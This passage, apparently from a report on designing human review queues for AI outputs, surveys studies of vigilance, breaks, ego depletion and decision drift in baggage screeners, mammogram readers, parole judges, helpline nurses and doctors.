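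Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested breaks with 71 professional screeners who inspected images of bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as European rules prescribe for screeners who do not change to another task, and the other worked without breaks. Everyone did this twice, three to five weeks apart, once with a weapon or bomb in half the bags and once with a weapon or bomb in one in eight.

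Neither group got worse. Discrimination, measured as d<sub>a</sub> to allow for bell curves of unequal width, rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then held steady. Breaks had no detectable effect on hits, false alarms, discrimination or threshold. Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress afterwards, but no more worry and no less engagement.

The threshold did move, and the direction depended on prevalence. Between the first and second 20 minutes, false alarms rose when half the bags contained a threat and fell when one in eight did, then levelled off. The researchers had told the screeners the prevalence beforehand, but the effect developed fully only with experience. It developed much the same way in both groups, so ten minutes away from the screen did not reset the screeners' expectations. A break is therefore unlikely to stop a reviewer from approving out of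 habit.

These results make a schedule of 20 minutes on and ten off, which requires 50% more reviewers, hard to justify by accuracy alone. Less distress benefits the reviewers and perhaps an employer who wants to keep them. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have confirmed a fall of two percentage points in the hit rate, which would matter in a queue where each miss has serious consequences.

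Some of the distress may have come from knowing that no break was coming. The group without breaks was already marking threats faster in the first 20 minutes, before the other group had rested. Buser and colleagues suggest that the prospect of working for an hour without a break had stressed the group. If so, breaks may help partly because people know they are coming.

Flexible breaks may work as well as fixed ones. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) in which students searched simulated baggage images for an hour, some with automated support they could adjust. They either took five or ten minutes off every 20 minutes or took breaks whenever they liked. Performance did not differ between the schedules. No group was denied breaks, so the study supports letting people choose their breaks but provides little evidence about whether they need any.

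### Short pauses and changes of task

Experiments with simpler tasks show more benefit from breaks. In *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), students watched small ovals flash for a fifth of a second and pressed a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. The task was hard enough that performance fell within minutes. Partway through, the students stopped for about 106 seconds to do one of several activities, then resumed the task.

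In the larger of the two experiments, with 521 students, discrimination changed as follows. The measure is A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination:

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ |
|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | +0.053 |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 |
| Remembering positions on the screen | −0.011 |
| Carrying on with the same task | −0.043 |

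Helton and Russell had predicted that switching tasks would help less the more the new task resembled the original. Only two of the 120 possible rankings of the five activities were consistent with depletion theory, and the results matched one of them. Helton and Russell argue that boredom is a poor explanation, since watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory game. Still, only the changes in performance after resting and after carrying on were statistically reliable on their own. In the first experiment, with 266 students, discrimination was as low after switching to the letter-watching task as after carrying on.

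This suggests that rotating reviewers from flagged text to flagged images may bring little relief, because both jobs consist of looking for rare violations. Switching to writing guidance or answering users' questions might help more, though not necessarily as much as a rest.

Helton and Russell kept their resting students informed of when work would resume. They note that waiting for a break to end can itself become a vigilance task if people do not know when it will end. Reviewers who must watch for urgent cases during a break may face the same problem.

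A much briefer interruption seemed to be enough in an experiment by Ariga and Lleras (2011). People performed a long visual vigilance task while keeping some digits in memory. Those who recalled the digits only at the end got steadily worse at the visual task, while those who had to recall them occasionally during it did not. Ariga and Lleras proposed that people become habituated to a goal that never changes, much as they stop noticing a constant sound, and that briefly dropping the goal renews it. *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012) disputed this, so a queue designer should not count on a few seconds of distraction to replace a break.

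In one experiment, 71 people listened for odd tones for an hour, with two rests of one, five or ten minutes. Their reactions sped up more after longer rests but then slowed more steeply, and the people who sped up most tended to slow down most later. This pattern fits the idea that rest makes people willing to put in more effort for a while. It also means that a trial that measures only the first few cases after a break will overstate the break's benefit.

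In a 2022 meta-analysis, Albulescu and colleagues pooled 22 samples of people who took micro-breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks slightly but reliably increased vigour and reduced fatigue. The average effect on performance, 0.16 standard deviations, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Performance improved reliably only on less demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped more. Deciding whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous is demanding, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect a five-minute break to improve reviewers' decisions. Like the baggage experiment, it is stronger evidence that people feel better after breaks than that they perform better.

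### What the ego depletion replications tell us

Much of the case for decision fatigue came from ego depletion, the theory that every act of self-control draws on a single limited store of willpower. In the standard experiment, people complete either a task that demands self-control or an easier version of it, then take a second, unrelated test. If the demanding task has run down their willpower, the people who did it should do worse on the second test.

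In 2016, 23 laboratories ran one such experiment together, with 2,141 participants. The average difference between the groups was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the first task had not been demanding enough. Vohs and colleagues then organised a further test and consulted experts on the theory when choosing the procedures. The results, published in 2021, covered 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories and showed an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If a brief spell of self-control does make people perform worse on the next task, the effect in these experiments was far too small to plan a work schedule around.

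This removes the best-known reason for expecting decision fatigue, but it does not show that the three-hundredth decision of the day is as good as the first. The replications used short tasks and looked for an effect that carries over from one kind of task to another, whereas time-on-task experiments follow people through the same task for much longer. Before the replications, Helton and Russell had already objected to critics who equated the two ideas. They argued that the vigilance decrement comes from the repeated use of particular mental abilities and does not involve a general store of willpower.

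Decisions could also drift over a shift for reasons other than depletion, such as habit, boredom or a wish to finish. Records of parole hearings and nurses' decisions therefore have to be judged separately from the laboratory results. For a designer, the failed replications mainly weaken the argument for a daily cap based only on the number of decisions, as if each one used up a fixed amount of willpower.

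### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Mistakes in a laboratory task, such as missing a zero among the Ds, harm nobody. Peter Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give a pointless task to people who have no reason to care about it. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic, but they cite similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance. High stakes might keep a reviewer attentive for longer, but they might also make an hour without breaks more stressful than it was for Buser's screeners, who knew that they could not let a real bomb through.

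The low prevalence of bad cases in real queues is even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. In Helton and Russell's first experiment a target appeared every 6.6 seconds on average, and Buser's screeners saw a threat in at least one bag in eight. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case, in a queue where 1% are bad, sees one bad case about every five hours, so an experiment would need 60 hours to show that person a dozen. It isn't obvious which way the higher prevalence in experiments biases the results. Rarer targets might let the mind wander more and make the decline steeper, or the threshold for flagging a case might already be so high at the start of a shift that it has little room to rise.

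Buser's screeners also received immediate feedback on every image that contained a threat, as they do at their airport. Most review queues cannot offer this, because nobody knows which approvals were wrong. Since feedback held off the decline in two of Robison and colleagues' three experiments, it may have helped the screeners stay accurate for an hour. Reviewers whose queue has no seeded test cases may not stay accurate for as long.

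Even the long experiments were short compared with a job. Ghylin's screeners worked for four hours, and Buser's worked for two one-hour sessions several weeks apart. Buser and colleagues thought that the distress of working without breaks might fade with practice, or might build up over months until it affected performance. Buser later took part in a four-month study at a working airport to find out.

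## Trials in working queues: airport baggage and breast screening

The airport in Buser's four-month study needed permission from the national aviation authorities because some of its screeners would review images for longer than the EU's normal limit of 20 minutes at a stretch. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets this limit, which applies only while images arrive without interruption, and requires at least ten minutes without images afterwards. Screeners do not have to rest during that time, and many move to other tasks at the checkpoint, such as searching by hand or helping passengers unpack.

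*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites only a personal communication from an airport security expert for the claim that the limit came from vigilance research. The Commission still kept the limit when it amended its rules in 2025 and 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed the tests that screeners must pass, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) dealt mostly with access to secure areas and with supplies.

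### Planted threats

Real bombs are too rare at checkpoints for airports to measure how well screeners detect them, so many airports use threat image projection, a form of seeded test case. The software picks passengers' bags at random and adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture on the screen. After the screener marks the threat or clears the bag, the software reveals the test and records the answer and the time taken. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, roughly one image in 45 contained a projected threat, and staff screened each of those bags again.

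The projections measure the hit rate and keep threats from becoming extremely rare, but they don't measure false alarms. Buser and colleagues knew how many bags screeners sent for a manual search, but not how many of those bags held something forbidden. A falling hit rate in such data could therefore reflect either poorer discrimination or a higher threshold for flagging a bag.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used such data from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, the study found no overall decline. But when screeners worked faster than the median pace of 5.4 images a minute, hits fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Misses therefore more than doubled, and most of the increase came in the ten minutes beyond the EU limit. This is probably the best evidence for the rule, but it applies only to busy periods.

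### Sessions of up to an hour

Buser and colleagues randomly divided the screeners at one checkpoint into two groups. One group kept to the usual 20-minute sessions. The other could screen for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired or could not concentrate. Both worked in a quiet room away from passengers. After 18 weeks, the researchers kept in the analysis everyone who had completed at least eight sessions. This left 22 people in the long-session group and 19 in the other, with 436,512 images between them.

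The two groups caught almost the same share of projected threats, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. The long-session group reported no more distress and somewhat more engagement, so the distress reported in the one-hour experiment did not build up over the months of this trial. But screeners differed so much that a comparison of 41 people could not rule out a gap of about four percentage points in either direction. The difference in session length was also smaller than it sounds, because the long sessions averaged 35 minutes.

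Within the long-session group, the effect of time depended on load, the number of images per minute. In the fitted model, the hit rate at high load drops from about 87% for bags early in a session to 81% for bags late in a session (one standard deviation before and after the average time). At average load it drops from 87% to 85%, which could be chance, and at low load it rises slightly. Screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for searching as a session went on. Only 15% of images came at high load, so limiting the load would have done little to raise the airport's overall hit rate.

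Screeners chose to end 129 of the 1,170 long sessions early, so the images from the fiftieth minute came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. This makes results from the late minutes look better than they would under a fixed schedule. In a survey afterwards, fifteen screeners said that on average screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes would be ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest raising the limit to 30 or 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

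Results from a much larger set of records are slightly less favourable. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 projected threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years at a European airport. The hit rate fell with time even within sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster when load was high. However, a sample this large makes very small changes detectable, and the same comparison of early and late bags gives a loss of about 0.6 percentage points at average load and 0.8 at high load. The sessions also ended before the period in which Meuter and Lacherez had found the steepest fall.

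Other differences in the same data are bigger. Screeners caught 1.14 percentage points more threats in a quiet remote room than beside the conveyor belt, although they may have been more willing to flag bags with no queue of passengers watching. The differences between screeners were larger still. In the model, a screener one standard deviation above average catches about 92% of projected threats, and a screener one standard deviation below average catches about 80%. Latscha and colleagues conclude that choosing and training screeners well has more potential than changing the room. The same reasoning applies to break schedules, at least for sessions this short.

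### Two readers in opposite orders

Breast screening lets researchers study longer runs of cases, with real cancers instead of planted targets. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a group settles disagreements. Readers work through the mammograms in batches, each usually covering the women screened on one machine in one day.

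Both readers normally read a batch of mammograms in the same order. If attention fades, both will be at their worst for the same women, those at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed having one reader start from the other end, which adds no reading time. Each reader would then be at their best for different women. The readers should disagree more often, because one would spot cancers that the other had missed, and settling those disagreements should lead to more cancers being detected.

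Earlier evidence gave some reason to expect a change over time. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The study had too few cases to tell whether detection also changed.

The trial ran for a year at 46 centres, more than half of the English service. Software assigned each batch at random as a reader opened it. In half of the batches the readers worked in opposite orders. In the rest they both worked forwards or both backwards, so that someone reading in reverse could not tell which group the batch was in. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported the results for 1,194,147 women:

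| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The trial's designers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the margin of error excludes a gain that large. Disagreements between readers did not increase either, which suggests that the readers had no pronounced dips in performance for the reversed order to offset. The result was the same at the 16 centres where second readers could not see the first reader's decision.

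The trial varied the order of cases and did not assign readers to take breaks or go without them. The median batch held only 35 women, and readers needed 20 to 30 minutes for a batch of 40, which is long enough for most of the vigilance decrement to appear in laboratory tasks. But many readers went straight on to another batch, and looking at one batch at a time cannot show what happens after two hours.

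The share of women the first reader recalled fell from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth, while their cancer detection stayed level. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommended batches of up to 60.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied longer runs by using the time of every decision in the trial's records to join batches that a reader had done in succession. They counted any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. By then, 2,046 cancers had been found within three years of a clear result, so they could estimate how many the readers had missed.

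When readers examined 200 women's mammograms without a break, cancer detection did not fall significantly. The recall rate fell steadily, from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the fortieth woman, 3.69% at the hundredth and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop from 4.66% to 3.24% would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. Since most recalled women turn out to be healthy, the share of correct decisions rose. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

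The trial helps to rule out differences between the women at the start and end of a session as the cause of the decline in recalls, because the two readers examined half of the batches in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also appeared among sessions of similar length, so it was not caused by cautious readers stopping early while brisk ones continued.

Breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% after any break of 20 minutes or more, before the rate fell again. The false alarm rate followed the same pattern, at 4.7% over the first 30 cases of the day and 4.3% over the first 30 after any break, against 3.5% once a reader was more than 90 cases into the day. The main visible effect of a break in breast screening was more recalls of healthy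 women. In Buser's one-hour experiment, ten minutes away from the screen did not reset the screeners' threshold. Longer breaks may do so, or the two tasks may differ.

Although the fall in detection was not significant, the data do not exclude a loss that would matter to a screening programme. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that every five extra cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with a margin from roughly 21% lower to 3% higher, so the data are also compatible with no loss. An 8% loss would mean about six fewer cancers detected for every 10,000 women whose mammograms are read at that point in a session.

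### A small loss in Norway

Norwegian radiologists did detect slightly fewer cancers as they went on. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, and treated a pause of 15 minutes as the end of a batch. Cancers that a reader correctly flagged fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth case to 3.9 at the sixtieth, 3.7 at the hundred-and-fiftieth and 3.4 at the three-hundredth. False alarms fell by more. The hit and false alarm rates they report allow a calculation of d′ and the threshold, c:

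| Position in batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Breast-screening readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases barely changed over 300 cases, but they needed stronger suspicion to flag a case as they went on. At the 150th case, they flagged 0.3 fewer cancers and 11 fewer healthy women per 1,000 readings than at the 10th, or about 37 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

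Some of the loss may come from the order of the cases rather than from the radiologists. The first three positions contained far more cancers than later ones, because staff sometimes told the next reader about a suspicious finding and the reader took that case first. Backmann and colleagues left out those positions when they calculated these rates. But moving cancers to the front also makes them rarer in the rest of the batch, and rarity alone can raise a reader's threshold for flagging a case. The hit rates are also too high throughout, because the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it.

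Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that the threshold for recall rose in both countries and that the rise led to more missed cancers in Norway. The effect of a rise depends on where the threshold starts. If readers recall women on minimal signs, raising it a little removes mostly healthy women from the recall list, but if they already want strong evidence, a further rise also removes women with cancer. English readers may have started with a lower threshold, since their programme found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women against Norway's 4.2. They also took longer over each case, so they could speed up with less risk of missing a cancer.

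The false alarm rates give this explanation little support. Norwegian radiologists flagged about 5% of healthy women early in a batch, slightly more than English readers did after a break, so they do not seem to be the stricter group. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncertain, because Norway screens women every two years and England every three, and the populations differ in risk.

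A simpler explanation is that the two studies hardly disagree. Detection in Norway was about 10% lower at the two-hundredth case than at the tenth, close to the English estimate of 8% over a similar run, but only the Norwegian estimate was precise enough to count as a decline. If so, expert readers who work for a long time raise their threshold for flagging a case, which avoids many false alarms but makes them miss a few more cancers.

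### How far the advice travels

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise screening programmes to let experts read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish, choose their own breaks and work without interruptions. Backmann and colleagues looked at a similar trend and suggested batches of 60 to 70. The recommendations differ partly over how many extra recalls one more detected cancer is worth, which cannot be determined from the reading data.

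The English advice is reasonable for mammograms, especially the part about interruptions, because readers are slower and raise more false alarms for a while after every fresh start. The researchers who gave it expect it to apply best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, and warn against assuming the same for other tasks. Even within radiology, the right batch length may vary. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study with test cases, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers did more than 50 scans in a batch. Each of those scans contains more images than a mammogram.

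Most AI review queues differ from breast screening in ways that make long sessions riskier. The English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, audit their results against their colleagues' and take an annual test, and a second person reads every case. A newly hired reviewer of chatbot answers may have a few weeks' training and no one checking the answers they approve.

The readers also decided when to stop. Comparing sessions of the same length does not remove this problem, because a reader who felt tired and stopped after 60 cases is missing from the figures for the 150th. The records show how people perform when they choose to continue, so they cannot establish how readers would perform if an employer turned an optional maximum of 200 cases into a quota.

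Whether a rising threshold is welcome depends on the harm done by false alarms and misses. It looks like an improvement in breast screening because most of the women recalled are healthy and few extra cancers are missed. In a queue where a wrongful block delays a user by two minutes and a miss helps somebody make a weapon, avoiding 37 false alarms would not make up for one more miss. Such a queue could give reviewers its most dangerous category straight after a break, when they are most likely to flag. The English data offer no firm evidence that this would catch more bad cases, so it would need testing with seeded cases.

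### Pace and duration

The baggage and breast screening studies give more reason to worry about long sessions at a high pace than about long sessions alone. Mammogram readers, who set their own pace, cut their time per case by a quarter over 200 cases, with at most a small loss of detection. Baggage screeners work at the speed of the conveyor belt, and their hit rate fell most in long sessions with many bags per minute.

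None of these studies randomly assigned people to a fast or slow pace. Buser and colleagues and Latscha and colleagues both measured load by how many images each screener got through, and Meuter and Lacherez measured it by images analysed per minute. A screener who hurries carelessly scores higher on either measure, so carelessness may explain part of the apparent effect of load.

The numbers do not transfer either. A pace of 5.4 images a minute is not a useful guide for a queue where each answer takes a minute to read. The share of time a reviewer spends deciding may transfer. Screeners in Buser's long sessions handled roughly seven images a minute at 3.6 seconds each, so they were not examining an image for more than half the session. Those gaps may have served as short rests. A review queue with a standing backlog has no such gaps, because the next case appears as soon as the reviewer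 closes the last one. It resembles the busy checkpoint more than the average one, even if every case gets three minutes.

Basing breaks on workload would fit the findings better than basing them on time alone. Reviewers could work for 40 minutes or longer when cases arrive slowly, and stop sooner after a busy stretch. The EU rule already does this to a small extent by exempting periods when the flow of images is interrupted.

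Staff time can also be used for a slower pace instead of more breaks. If the 11.25 people in the earlier example of 1,200 cases a day took ten minutes off after every 40 minutes of review instead of every 20, they would review for 80% of the shift instead of two thirds, and could spend 3.6 minutes on each case instead of three. For a team that is struggling to keep up, the slower pace is probably the better use of the time, if reviewers spend the extra 36 seconds per case reading.

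## Work records: do decisions drift over a shift?

Airports know which threats they planted, and breast screening programmes eventually learn who had cancer, so researchers there can tell good decisions from bad ones. Most workplaces have only a log of who decided what, and when. Anyone who runs a review queue can look for fatigue in its log, but a pattern that looks like fatigue can have several other causes.

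### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) describes the best-known pattern, found in 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards over 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the share returned to about 65%.

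Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions wore the judges out and pushed them towards the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rejections did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings, with written verdicts about half as long. Nearly half of the rejections only postponed the decision.

This reading holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, obtained another 227 decisions, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they win parole less often, so the success rate would fall even if the judges stayed fresh. In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger and colleagues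 wrote that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was still as steep.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce nearly the same curve. This judge hears cases in random order but has a rough time limit for each session, and takes the break early if the next case looks too long to fit. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit near the end of a session. In Glöckner's example, with five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all requests succeed, only about 13% of the cases that fit into those last minutes would be favourable. The judge then starts the next session with the long case he postponed, which raises the success rate straight after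 the break.

The judge in this simulation has to guess a case's length before opening it, perhaps from the thickness of the file, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case. The false pattern disappeared when Glöckner removed this guessing. It returned, still without the guessing, when he both left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

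The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the study. Glöckner converts the drop to 1.96 standard deviations, whereas the large ego depletion replications found almost no effect. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, in Nautilus, argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large. The study remains popular, and *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) objects to its frequent use as an argument for bringing AI into the courts.

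Newer data from the same boards show a weaker decline. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The team includes two of the original researchers. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. Prisoners late in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline appeared both among those with lawyers and among those without. Glöckner's explanation predicts longer cases at the start of a session, but the team found no such difference. The decline also remained when they excluded the last five minutes of every session.

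These checks make it harder to dismiss the whole effect as an artefact, but accounts of how cases were ordered still conflict. The 2011 paper says the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, yet only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random.

Meier and colleagues also tracked the prisoners afterwards, which few studies of this kind do. The share who later returned to prison rose by about one percentage point with each later place in a session. They infer that early release reduces reoffending, in which case the refusals late in a session did harm. But the same pattern would appear if prisoners who were already more likely to return to prison tended to be heard later. The researchers checked twelve characteristics and found no such tendency in eleven of them.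 The exception was legal representation.

### Two nurse helplines

Telephone helplines staffed by nurses resemble review queues more closely than parole boards do. Calls arrive one after another, nurses don't choose which to take, and they must decide how urgently each caller needs care. Two studies of these helplines reached different conclusions about breaks.

*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish helpline. The cautious choice was to have the caller see another health professional the same day. The odds of that choice rose by 5.5% (margin of error 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call a nurse had taken since the last break. They rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. At that rate, a nurse who referred half of all callers just after a break would refer about 60% just before the next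 one. The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of drift in the records of 174 nurses in Sweden. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

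The first test compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken four. Both groups drew calls from the same pool in a practically random order, so their callers should have been alike. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from zero to 0.10. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, which could easily be chance.

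The second test looked at busy stretches and compared the five calls before a break with the five after it. Nurses gave slightly lower urgency ratings before the break and were slightly less likely to choose their usual rating. Both differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

Andersson and colleagues summarised the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. All four favoured no effect by more than 22 to one. But a Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers allow for in advance. For urgency, they stated that they assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, on a scale only four points long. Most of the curve therefore covered impossible effects, which tilted the comparison against any realistic one. A rough recalculation from the published estimates,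 using a narrower curve scaled to the 0.2 standard deviations the study was designed to detect, leaves the evidence on urgency ratings in overlapping shifts about even. In the same recalculation, the two break tests still favour no effect by about ten to one.

The Swedish records rule out a large drift in urgency ratings over a six-hour shift, but not a small one. The Scottish nurses' decisions did not change over the shift either. The results from the two helplines conflict only over breaks. Although the Swedish records cover 231,000 calls, the break test for urgency ratings used only about 3,800, roughly as many as the Scottish study.

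The Swedish study also compared calls at fairly similar points between breaks. A nurse took about 21 calls in a typical shift with two or three breaks, which leaves five to seven calls between breaks, though busy stretches may have been longer. With seven calls in each stretch, the average position is fifth for the last five calls before a break and third for the first five after it, a difference of only two places. At the Scottish rate, two places would raise the odds of a cautious choice by 11%, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The Swedish margin of error for urgency ratings ends at 0.02, so the data count against an effect of the Scottish size, but much less strongly than the Bayes factors imply.

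Differences in measurement could explain the rest. Andersson and colleagues had no record of breaks, so they counted any gap of 8 to 40 minutes between calls as a break. A nurse who spent 20 minutes on paperwork would have counted as rested, which would make a real effect look smaller. The Scottish study counted same-day referrals, and a nurse could become more willing to refer people without rating them as much more urgent.

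The Scottish result has its own weakness because the number of calls since a nurse's last break was not randomly assigned. If nurses tend to take breaks when the helpline is quiet, the calls just before a break will differ from those just after the previous one. The Swedish comparison of overlapping shifts avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of a long shift, not of a break.

Neither study shows whether the nurses' decisions were right. Some of the extra Scottish referrals may have gone to people who needed them.

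### Doctors and inspectors

Radiology records come closer to measuring errors, because a second reading can reveal a mistake in the first. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 2,922,377 examinations. Major discrepancies between readings were more common in long shifts, in shifts with many cases, and in the later part of a shift. In a smaller study of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, the discrepancy rate was 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that.

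Patients who arrive late in a long, busy shift may be sicker and their scans harder to read. Experiments with fixed sets of images avoid this problem. In one that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In another, with chest scans, only the trainees got worse. Twelve radiologists scored 0.926 by day and 0.806 after a night shift, but loss of sleep alone could explain that drop, whatever the number of decisions. Together with the shift records, these experiments support limiting very long shifts more than they support scheduling a break every 20 minutes.

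Family doctors' choices also change during the day. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian doctors. With every 15 additional patients, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins (which lower cholesterol) and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. The researchers had predicted these trends because prescribing an antibiotic is often easier than explaining why the patient does not need one, whereas preventive drugs take some persuasion. They found the same three trends in records from a decade earlier. They had also predicted that doctors would prescribe more opioids and sedatives, but opioid prescribing did not change and sedative prescribing fell slightly.

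The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for everything that affects when patients come. For example, people with sudden infections may take the late appointments left after patients coming for routine checks have booked the morning. Doctors saw about 15 patients on an average recorded day, so the figures for the fortieth patient come from unusually busy doctors, who may prescribe differently all day.

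Food-safety inspectors drifted in the opposite direction from the Scottish nurses. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. They also cited fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them at work past their usual finishing time. This second pattern looks more like a wish to go home than exhaustion, and an extra break would make it worse by pushing the last inspection later.

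A daily count of errors can mislead, even when the errors are real, because handling more cases creates more chances for error. In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) tracked 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and looked for events such as dangerously low blood sugar or two prescribed drugs that counteract each other. Events did not become more likely as doctors worked more days in a row, but each additional patient raised the odds of at least one event that day by 10.7%. The researchers concluded that heavy workloads may threaten care.

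Most of that increase may simply reflect the larger number of patients. At least one event occurred on 23% of days, and doctors typically had 13 patients. If each patient's risk is the same however busy the doctor is, a fourteenth patient raises the odds of at least one event by about 9%. Errors per shift in a review queue would also rise with the number of cases, so errors per case are a better measure for comparing busy and quiet days.

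### Many positive results, few clear predictions

The 2025 *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, by Maier, Powell and colleagues, covered 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers found a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they had tested for decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so many of these effects are more than chance, but the review does not establish that fatigue causes them. It found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately, usually with a stand-in such as the time of day.

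Andersson and colleagues add that researchers can interpret almost any change as decision fatigue after the fact. Researchers have counted more referrals by nurses, more antibiotics and fewer operations as signs of it. Persson, one of the Swedish researchers, had previously reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation but only about 20% of their last, and had attributed the drop to decision fatigue. Because the theory can fit both more and less intervention, researchers need to state in advance which choice is the easy one.

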